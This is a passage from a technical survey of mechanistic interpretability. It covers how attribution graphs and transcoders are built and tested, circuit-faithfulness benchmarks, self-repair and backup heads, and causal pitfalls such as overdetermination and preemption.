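The links became much sparser in Pythia models, while the autoencoders reconstructed the activations only slightly less well and the features stayed about as interpretable. The derivative $J_{ij}$ describes only the effect of small changes, but Farnik and colleagues found that the relation between the features was mostly linear, so a small derivative usually meant a weak link.

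The penalty imposes local dominance, so finding few parents afterwards is no evidence that the model works that way. As a control, however, Farnik and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with random weights, which has no learned computation, and it produced far less sparsity than in the trained model. The penalty therefore seems to use some structure that the model learned. The comparison covers one MLP at a time and doesn't show that the sparse description is the one that best predicts the model's behaviour.

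Sparsely connected transcoders apply the same idea across layers. During training, a mask chooses a small, fixed set of earlier features for each feature and removes its connections to all others. The graph then needs no cut-off, because two features are either connected or not. In a preliminary trial on Pythia-70M, reconstruction got worse as the number of connections fell, and features with about 100 connections each were often but not always interpretable. Feature splitting is part of the difficulty, because a feature that ought to depend on "animal" may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard" and "cat", and a limit on connections then forces it to drop some of them.

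Sparse attention training gives the model itself fewer connections. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with gates that can switch an attention connection off completely. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention connections, and its error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo used 0.44%, and its error rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models had up to a hundred times fewer edges than those in the originals.

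Draye and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the original attention is redundant. The result shows that a model can predict text almost as well with very few attention connections. But retraining can shift computation from a hundred weak connections to one strong one, so a graph of the retrained model may show a dominant parent that the original did not have.

Weight-sparse transformers go further by limiting the number of nonzero weights during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports small circuits that still work when the rest of the model is replaced with average activations, but calls circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". The researchers picked three tasks that looked simple and had to interpret the circuits by hand. Barez and colleagues list unstable training and difficulty with scaling as the approach's main limits, so for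 now it can't make the largest models' graphs small.

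## Testing recorded graphs by changing the model

A graph can match every recorded value and still be wrong about how the model would respond to a change, so researchers test graphs by intervening on the original model. They can delete the parts the graph keeps, delete everything else, or change one node and check whether later nodes change as expected from the arrows.

### Deleting the graph, or everything else

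If a small circuit still gives the model's answer after researchers delete everything else, it is sufficient. If the answer disappears when they delete the circuit, something in the circuit is necessary. Arora and colleagues put both results on one scale. Let $m$ be a score such as the difference between two logits, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit working alone, $\bar C$ the model without the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate node replaced. Then

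$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Most papers call the first ratio "faithfulness". A perfect circuit scores 1 on sufficiency and 0 on completeness. Suppose the full model's logit for "have" is 4 higher than its logit for "has", and this difference is 0 with every node replaced, 3.6 with the circuit alone and 2 with the circuit deleted. Sufficiency is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.5. The circuit is nearly enough to produce the difference, but half of the difference remains without it, so the model has other ways of producing it.

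A good completeness score is weak evidence that a graph is complete. If an answer depends on a chain of ten steps, removing any one step breaks the answer, so a graph that contains only one of the ten would still score well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, doesn't score real models on completeness because a model's performance is so easy to damage.

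### What takes the place of a deleted part

Every deletion replaces the original value with another, and the same attention head can look essential or irrelevant depending on the replacement. Suppose a head adds 10 to the right name's logit on the prompt under study, 6 on average over similar text, and 9 on the comparison prompt. Setting the head to zero removes 10, using the average removes 4, and patching in the value from the comparison prompt removes only 1.

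Each choice suits a different question. In the benchmark's version of the indirect object task, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and the prompt ends with "Nick offered a nail to". The comparison prompt changes this second "Nick" to "Bob". In both prompts the model has to work out that a name should come next, so patching leaves that computation intact, and a circuit can omit it and still score well. A graph built from one run includes this computation. Those edges help explain why the model wrote "John" at all, but they aren't needed to explain why it wrote "John" rather than "Nick".

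Random edges are a weak control when a method selects edges that carry a lot of attention, as in Manvi and Tajreen's test. A fair control has to match the selected parts on the property used to select them, such as activation size or attention weight.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested methods on four models and four tasks, using patching for every deletion. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model. If $f(C_k)$ is the sufficiency of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges, the benchmark's two summary scores are

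$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, even when they favour it more than the model does. CMD, the circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit's confidence is from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best. With these ten sizes, a method whose circuits recover none of the model's performance until they contain the whole model gets a CMD of about 0.75.

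The table compares Ferrando and Voita's backward search, called information flow routes, with two gradient methods and with patching each edge separately. The integrated gradients method repeats the gradient estimate at five points between the two prompts. All figures are CMD scores, and the last row is the average over all 11 task-model combinations.

| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Patching each edge |
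|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not run |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | not run |
| Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 | not run |
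| Average of 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.07 | – |

Information flow routes did better than random circuits in eight cases and worse in three. A score of 0.83 means that some of the circuits must have been further from the full model's answer than a model with every edge replaced.

The lack of a comparison prompt explains only part of this. When Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching with average activations in place of the comparison prompt, its average CMD rose from 0.08 to 0.19, still far better than 0.61. A more important reason is probably that the routes don't depend on which answer the researcher wants to explain, while the gradient methods start from the difference between two particular answers. The benchmark also evaluates one circuit for a whole task, so Mueller and colleagues had to adapt a method that Ferrando and Voita designed for single predictions.

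The routes did much better on a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit for the indirect object task. For this model, they measured how often an edge in the circuit ranked above one outside it. The figure was 0.71 for both information flow routes and integrated gradients, and 0.44 for random scores.

Patching each edge separately measures every edge's effect exactly, but it scored only 0.28 on this model. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as explanations, that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. Exact measurements of single edges are therefore a poor standard for judging a whole graph.

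*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD gives worse scores to methods that correctly identify components that oppose the answer. These components get large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower its sufficiency. The objection is fair for small circuits, but the full model contains the same components, and a circuit with the right balance of supporting and opposing components would still score well on CMD.

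CMD also depends little on the small graphs that people read. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the range of the integral, so a method could do badly at all of these sizes and its score would worsen by about 0.01.

Later results suggest that a single run can be enough. Arora and colleagues report that RelP, the single-backward-pass method behind their neuron graphs, is the best attribution method on this benchmark. In their own tests on subject–verb agreement, RelP beat integrated gradients with ten backward passes in every setting except autoencoder features of the residual stream. They also report that neurons remain a sparse basis for circuits when a baseline of zero replaces the comparison prompt. The poor scores of information flow routes therefore seem to come from how that method scores edges, not from its use of a single run.

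### Testing the arrows

Deleting nodes tests which ones belong in the graph but not whether the arrows between them are right. If someone kept the same 200 neurons and shuffled all the arrows, the sufficiency score would not change.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the arrows in their attribution graphs on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in turn, measured how much every later feature changed, and compared the changes with the influence implied by the graph, summed over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.72, so the graph's ranking accounts for about half (0.72² ≈ 0.52) of the variation in the measured ranking.

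This is good evidence that strong influence in the graph usually means a strong effect in the model. But both quantities are absolute values, so the correlation would be the same even if an arrow had the wrong sign, for example if the graph showed one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses.

Some of the agreement is also close to automatic. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Once attention is frozen, the direct effect of A on B runs through fixed linear weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an intervention on A is therefore almost guaranteed to confirm the arrow from A to B. The more informative test is whether C and the word also respond.

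Their case studies mostly tested the direction of an effect, not its size. They changed whole groups of features at once and usually tried several layers, keeping the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push a feature well below zero to change the output. In the acronym example, subtracting the normal activation of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect, while subtracting five times as much had a clear one. This supports the claim that the feature promotes the answer, but it doesn't confirm the number on the feature's arrow.

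### How the errors grow

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model, which the graph describes, with the original model. They made the same small change to both and recorded how each one's activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

These two numbers fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them, as a fraction of their squared length, is

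$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4 .$$

After one layer, then, the replacement model's shift is typically about the right size but points some 37 degrees away from the true one.

Over later layers, the predicted direction of the change becomes gradually less accurate, and the predicted size becomes very inaccurate. Larger transcoders had worse errors in size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately. Lower reconstruction error therefore does not necessarily mean better predictions of how the model responds to changes.

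Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model divides by a number twice as large, so the next block receives a vector of the usual length. The replacement model still divides by the old number, so its next block receives a vector twice as long. The features there respond too strongly, their output makes the stream longer still, and the error grows with every layer. This would explain why the sizes diverge so much while the directions remain correlated. Repeating the comparison on a model without normalisation, such as the GPT-2 that Baroni and colleagues retrained, would test this directly.

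The true errors are probably larger than these figures, because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in the original model too. In normal use, a change would also alter where later heads attend. The per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

### Graphs of an image generator

*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The test covers 86 graphs, each of which explains one feature in either the image-processing or the text-processing part of the network. For each graph, the researchers ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original model, with its attention free to change, and measured the effect on the other 29. The median Spearman correlation between these effects and the graph's influence scores was 0.69 for image features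 and 0.56 for text features.

The correlations varied widely around the medians, from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features, so someone who builds a single graph can't assume it is as good as the median. The graphs also came from the paper's own case studies, and because the test used only the most influential features in each graph, it could not detect important features that the graph had missed. Ordinary correlations, which depend more on the largest effects, were 0.78 and 0.76, so the graphs are better at picking out the strongest connections than at ranking the rest.

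The paper also measures how much of each feature's input a graph accounts for. After pruning, the contributions differed from the recorded total by a median of 11% for image features and 8% for text features. These contributions include those from error nodes, which explain nothing, so the graphs explain less than about 90% of the input. For image features, other features supplied an average of 46% of the total and error nodes 30%, with most of the rest coming from the input embeddings and from contributions that the procedure had dropped. For text features, other features supplied 84%.

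Pruning can even make a graph look more complete. If the true total is 100 and the graph has already lost a contribution of −10, the remaining contributions add up to 110. Removing another contribution of +10 brings the sum to 100, although the graph now omits both contributions.

The text graphs accounted for much more of their targets than the image graphs did, but they ranked the effects of ablation less accurately.

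*DifFRACT* includes one experiment with a demanding control. The image model tends to draw objects in their usual colours, so a request for a white stop sign often produces a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three other features, and compared ways of choosing those three. Choosing them from the attribution graph gave the requested colour in 82.1% of 240 images. Choosing features that were often active at the same time as the red feature, which can be found without a graph, gave it in 76.7%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%. If the only comparison had been with the unmodified model, which gave the right colour in 36.2% of images, the graph would have looked far more useful.

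### The right output by another mechanism

A transcoder can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this happens with the small network that computes absolute values using two neurons per number. A transcoder that trains on random inputs learns almost exactly those neurons. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that adds

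$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. Training favours it because of the sparsity penalty, since one active feature now does the work of three. But the original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network never learned.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and no other feature is active. At $p$, the feature's value is $3 - 2 = 1$, and the transcoder's first three outputs are correctly $(1, 1, 1)$. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original network outputs $(0.5, 1, 1)$, but the feature falls to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$.

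An attribution graph for $p$ would connect all three inputs to all three outputs through this feature, even though each output depends on only one input. The graph would have no error nodes, because the reconstruction is perfect. Changing a single input to the original network would reveal the mistake.

Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the MLP's derivatives as well as its output, by adding the penalty

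$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{Transcoder}} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where each $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. It might work less well in real models. If each neuron helps to represent several concepts, the MLP's derivatives include side effects of this sharing that a good transcoder should not copy. Olah calls the work very preliminary.

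A per-layer transcoder's computation can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because it has to match the MLP's output at every layer with a single nonlinear step. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained and can learn shortcuts, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates. If a shortcut produces the same behaviour as the model on every input, researchers can't detect it by changing the input, so they have to change one of the intermediate values instead.

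### What checking costs

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs can be wrong, and describe them as sources of hypotheses that researchers must test with interventions. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the work needed to explain a computation includes those tests.

Building a complete feature graph can save little compute over ablation. It takes about one backward pass per active feature. Ablating each feature once would take the same number of forward passes and would measure its effect on the output and on every later feature. Unlike these ablations, the graph breaks those effects down into separate routes. For *DifFRACT*, building and testing one graph took a median of 40 minutes on an H100, and the case studies used about 150 graphs.

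Methods that score everything at once save much more computation. A five-token sentence involves about 2.25 million neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP can score them all in two passes, and checking the top 200 individually takes another 200 passes. Ablating every neuron individually would take over 10,000 times as many.

Those 200 checks can show that a neuron doesn't belong in the graph, but not that an important one is missing. A sufficiency test covers all the omitted neurons in one pass, but their effects may cancel out. Testing a random sample of them one at a time avoids this problem, but could still miss many that matter. If 300 randomly chosen neurons from outside the graph all have no effect, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the omitted neurons matter individually, which in this example could still be 22,500 neurons.

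## Causes that one run cannot reveal

Checking omitted neurons one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. Recorded graphs can also miss causes even if every recorded number is right, because different mechanisms can produce the same numbers on one input.

### Two causes that are each enough

If a neuron outputs $\min(1, a+b)$, and $a$ and $b are both 1 on a given run, the output is 1. Removing either input alone leaves the output at $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, while removing both lowers it to 0.

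Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would have shattered it. According to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without that cause. By this definition, the shattering depends on neither throw.

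*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that ablation has the same problem. A search that removes one component at a time would drop both $a$ and $b$. Attribution patching can also miss them, because the neuron's slope is zero once its inputs add up to more than 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 0.5 to each input, so a graph built from these scores is better here because it includes both causes.

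The shares narrow down which combinations to test, although they don't show that either input would have been enough on its own. The 200 highest-scoring neurons in a graph form 19,900 pairs, compared with about 2.5 trillion pairs for the 2.25 million neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses on a five-token sentence.

It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Redundancy is common, but the effects of redundant components usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Mueller still thinks it is a mistake to accept a few missed causes for the sake of a quick search. Models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the search would keep missing the same kinds.

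### Backups that stay silent

Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption. Recorded graphs handle preemption less well because the backup cause had no effect on the run.

Suppose one component outputs $p = 1$, a later component computes $q = \max(0, 1-p)$, and the network outputs $p + q$. Since $q$ is 0, a graph recorded from this run assigns the whole output to $p$ and omits $q$. The graph describes this run fairly but is a poor predictor of what happens when $p$ changes, because setting $p$ to 0 raises $q$ to 1 and leaves the output the same.

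In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit after they ablated the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the contribution, since ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller.

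In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda later found such self-repair in several models on ordinary text, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

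Self-repair can come from heads that are already active, as well as from silent backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of GPT-2 small's self-repair on the indirect object task to two heads that lower the correct name's logit. When researchers knock out the main heads that copy the name, these two heads attend to it less and so lower its logit less. Backup heads instead attend to the name more and copy it. A recorded graph can show the two heads lowering the name's logit, but not that this effect depends on the main copying heads.

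Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that patching more attention heads can do less damage. They patched GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect object prompts, using comparison prompts with three different names. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 logits, but patching all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 logits to the lead when the circuit is intact and subtract 1.08 when it is patched, so no single contribution score can describe their effect in both cases.

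Some of the heads known as backups did not act as backups in this test. Three of the four that most resemble the main copying heads had about the same effect whether or not those were working. But another backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were missing, and another went from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways parents can combine. In an AND relation every parent is necessary, in an OR relation any one is enough, and in an ADDER relation each contributes separately.

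The table gives a simple example of each. In the original run, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and in the comparison run, both are 0. "Removing" $a$ means putting its comparison value into the original run, and "restoring" it means putting its original value into the comparison run.

| Relation | Formula | Output | Integrated gradients shares | Loss from removing $a$ | Gain from restoring $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
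| AND | $ab$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | $\min(1, a+b)$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | $(a+b)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

AND, OR and ADDER gates with the same inputs, output and shares would have identical recorded graphs. We can tell them apart by removing one input while the other is present, then restoring it while the other is absent. The output lost in the first test minus the output gained in the second measures the interaction between the inputs, which is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER.

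*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports the effects of restoring each head in GPT-2 small and of removing it. Restoring one of the main copying heads raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.29, as in an OR relation. The heads that help detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored alone but a clear effect when removed, as in an AND relation.

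Either measurement alone gives a distorted ranking of the heads. The copying head ranks first by restoring and twelfth by removing. All nine heads that help detect the repeated name rank in the top 26 by removing, but only one of them does by restoring.

To sort a model's connections, Chen and colleagues build one circuit by removing connections and another of equal size by restoring them. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the first circuit, OR if it appears only in the second, and ADDER if it appears in both. The sizes have to match because a much larger circuit would contain many ADDER connections that the other lacks, and these would get the wrong label.

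The labels were tested on GPT-2 small by deleting one or two connections into the same component. Deleting two AND connections did about as much damage as deleting one. Deleting one OR connection did little damage, and deleting two ADDER connections did much more than deleting one. Some of this pattern is expected, because the labels already depend on what happens when single connections change.

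In a comparison with the known indirect object circuit, OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while AND connections typically came from heads with different functions. One would expect this pattern if OR relations join interchangeable backups and AND relations join different steps of a computation.

Real heads don't always fit these three relations. Removing one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name halved the harm done by each of the two heads that oppose the right answer. A head that hurts the answer in one context and helps it in another fits none of them.

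### Holding the backups in place

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes a remedy for preemption from the philosophy of causation. When we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause. In a network, this means patching a component while pinning some later components, called witnesses, to their recorded values. In the backup example above, pinning $q$ at 0 and removing $p$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.

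If every later head and MLP were held fixed, only a component's direct effect on the output would remain. Direct logit attribution estimates this direct effect from the recorded values alone, so it can identify a main component even when ablation makes that component look unimportant.

In GPT-2 small, patching the main copying heads lowered the score by 0.14, and patching their backups lowered it by 0.74. With witnesses, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

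Researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin or which to patch together, and there are too many combinations to try them all. *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, a program that learns which attention heads to patch. It gives each head an adjustable score, draws sets of heads according to these scores and patches them, then uses gradients to favour the sets that do the most damage. It can also pin a random selection of later heads. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only together, then shrink to help separate the important heads from the rest.

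The tests cover five tasks on each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average scores over the 15 combinations, with extra weight on small circuits. "Kill" measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the researchers patch the circuit. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the researchers patch all the heads outside the circuit.

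| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is hardly better than patching each head separately. The top row has an advantage because Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues chose the tuned settings by their scores on the same measure. On the slowest task for Llama, JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head, but it was slower on the two smaller models.

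Starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them worked better than training on single heads, which supports the idea that combinations matter. Pinning was less useful. Pinning all the eligible heads lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the other two.

This may be because pinning identifies the heads that produced the output on the recorded run, while the kill score lets all the other heads react. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads will score badly, because those heads can then take over.

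### Chains that cancel out

Even when every arrow in a graph is correct, a reader who follows a path of arrows can wrongly conclude that the first variable affects the last. Let $B = A$ and $C = B - A + 1$. Changing $A$ changes $B$, and changing $B$ while holding $A$ fixed changes $C$. But changing $A$ and letting $B$ respond has no effect on $C$, which is always 1. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life.

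If the arrows keep their signs, the two routes from $A$ to $C$ add up to $1 - 1 = 0$. The influence matrix that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning takes absolute values before adding, so the routes don't cancel. When $A$ is 1, the inputs to $C$ are 1 from $B$, −1 from $A$ and the constant 1, so each gets a third of the influence. $A$ also gets the third that passes through $B$, which brings its total to 67%. When $A$ is 10, its total is $20/21$, or 95%, so $A$ appears to account for almost all of $C$ even though it has no effect on it.

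Absolute values still make sense for pruning. Deleting either route would make $C$ appear to depend on $A$, so the graph should keep both. But the influence score does not predict what happens when $A$ changes.

When $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$, $A$ is guaranteed to cause $C$ if every route from $A$ to $C$ passes through $B$ and $A$ can bring about every value of $B$. Mueller thinks single neurons, heads and features will rarely meet this condition, because a network has so many parallel routes. The whole residual stream vector can be a bottleneck of this kind, but it is hard to interpret.

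Some nodes that have no effect on the output still help explain the model's computation, so deleting all of them would go too far. Mueller examined a feature in Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists. In an earlier circuit, this feature had no incoming arrows, because the method kept only nodes that affected the final answer. Mueller instead traced what caused the feature itself to activate, and found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers in any order, then for increasing sequences. These help explain how the model builds the feature, although the new graph also included less useful features, such as one for a citation format common in the sample.

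### Features that stay off

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. Suppose a "known name" feature $k$ suppresses a "can't answer" feature $c = \max(0, 1-k)$, and the logit for giving an answer is $2 - 3c$. When $k$ is 1, $c$ is 0 and the logit is 2. If $k$ were 0, $c$ would be 1 and the logit would fall to −1. An attribution graph of the run with $k = 1$ contains only active features, so it omits $c$ and has no path from $k$ to the answer.

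Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for known people, or for questions with known answers, suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Claude made up an answer, we therefore have to find out why the "can't answer" features were off. *Do I Know This Entity?* provides separate evidence that language models use information about whether they recognise an entity, such as an athlete or a film. It describes directions in the model's activations that indicate this recognition. Changing activations along these directions made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones.

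Deciding which inactive features to include is difficult because Claude's largest transcoder has 30 million features, and more than 99.999% of them are inactive at a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. Features found this way can be added to the graph as extra nodes.

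They also suggest looking for inactive features that would turn on if a single active feature were ablated. This needs no second prompt, but it would miss a feature that either of two others could keep off by itself.

In principle, the saved activations from one run contain more information about silent features than the graph shows. They are enough to calculate the inputs to $c$, which are 1 from its bias and −1 from $k$. One could therefore search for silent features with large positive inputs that other features cancel. But among 30 million features, many probably have large opposing inputs that don't affect the answer, so a contrast prompt would still help narrow the search.

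### What a second run adds

A second run can also supply the values for an intervention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They made a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features in it. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state than deleting the Texas features would be, because the researchers could predict a specific new answer.

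The choice of second run also determines which causes it can reveal. On the indirect object task, the second prompt can swap the two names or use three different names. Swapping them leaves a repeated name in the prompt, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on both prompts. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, one of these heads ranked second of 144 with three different names but fell outside the top 26 with swapped names. Ferrando and Voita saw a similar effect on the greater-than task, where the known heads looked less important when the comparison prompt changed.

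The choice of contrast prompt also affects the measured interactions. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the effects of removing and restoring heads was 0.92 when the contrast prompt swapped the names and 0.51 when it used three different names. Similar prompts change the activations less, which limits how large the interactions can be. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the two prompts are nearly the same.

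Even a well-chosen second run may not identify a single circuit. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an online article about a toy network, tests candidate circuits by swapping either the circuit or everything outside it between two runs. Several circuits tied for the best score when only the effect of the circuit itself was measured. Testing the rest of the network as well singled out one set of nodes, but different sets of arrows between those nodes still had identical scores.

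### What follows from knowing the equations

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds against drawing causal conclusions from observation alone. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, in which evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on a higher one. The lowest rung is about whether two things occur together, the middle rung is about whether changing one changes the other, and the top rung is about whether a change would have made a difference in a particular case.

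Activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request contain information about the refusal, but something earlier may cause both the activations and the refusal. Changing the activations can show that they affect refusal on the tested prompts. Explaining why one particular jailbreak worked requires knowing what change would have made the model refuse that prompt.

By this standard, a record of one run is on the lowest rung, but people often treat recorded graphs as answers to questions on the top rung. The AND, OR and ADDER examples show the problem because all three have the same recorded values.

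But researchers know much more about a network than those values. McGrath and colleagues argue that a network's computation graph is its causal graph, because it specifies exactly how every activation depends on its parents. Anyone who can read the three formulas can tell AND from OR without an experiment. Researchers can also rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else as it was, whereas a doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it at the same moment. Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories remain the most practical choice for neural networks because counterfactuals are so easy to obtain.

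This is a good reply for claims about activations, because the input and the weights together determine the result of any specified change. But finding that result generally requires recomputing everything that depends on the changed activation, which is an intervention. Single-run methods avoid the recomputation by using frozen constants and rules for sharing credit, and these shortcuts introduce errors.

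The reply is weaker for claims about concepts. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet near them. Similarly, two descriptions of a feature can fit every prompt and intervention tried so far. If a feature is always active when a request is both harmful and rudely worded, the equations give the exact effect of removing it but don't show whether it represents harm or rudeness. To find out, researchers have to test harmful requests that are polite and harmless ones that are rude.

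## Drawing conclusions from recorded graphs

Even a graph with no wrong arrows needs a person to interpret it. Someone has to choose the prompt, label the nodes, group them, pick out a path and decide which other prompts the explanation covers. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to a wrong explanation of a correct graph.

### Which prompts get explained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. Each case is evidence that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not that it is common.

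Suppose a model uses mechanism A on half of all prompts and mechanism B on the other half, and graphs show A on 40% of the prompts that use it and B on 10% of the prompts that use it. Overall, 25% of the graphs succeed, but 80% of the successful graphs show A.

Something similar may affect the best-known case, in which Claude writes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" led Claude to write a second line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line, so they were not just finding what they had looked for. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, so we can't conclude that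 Claude plans half of its rhymes.

### Labels that fit the examples

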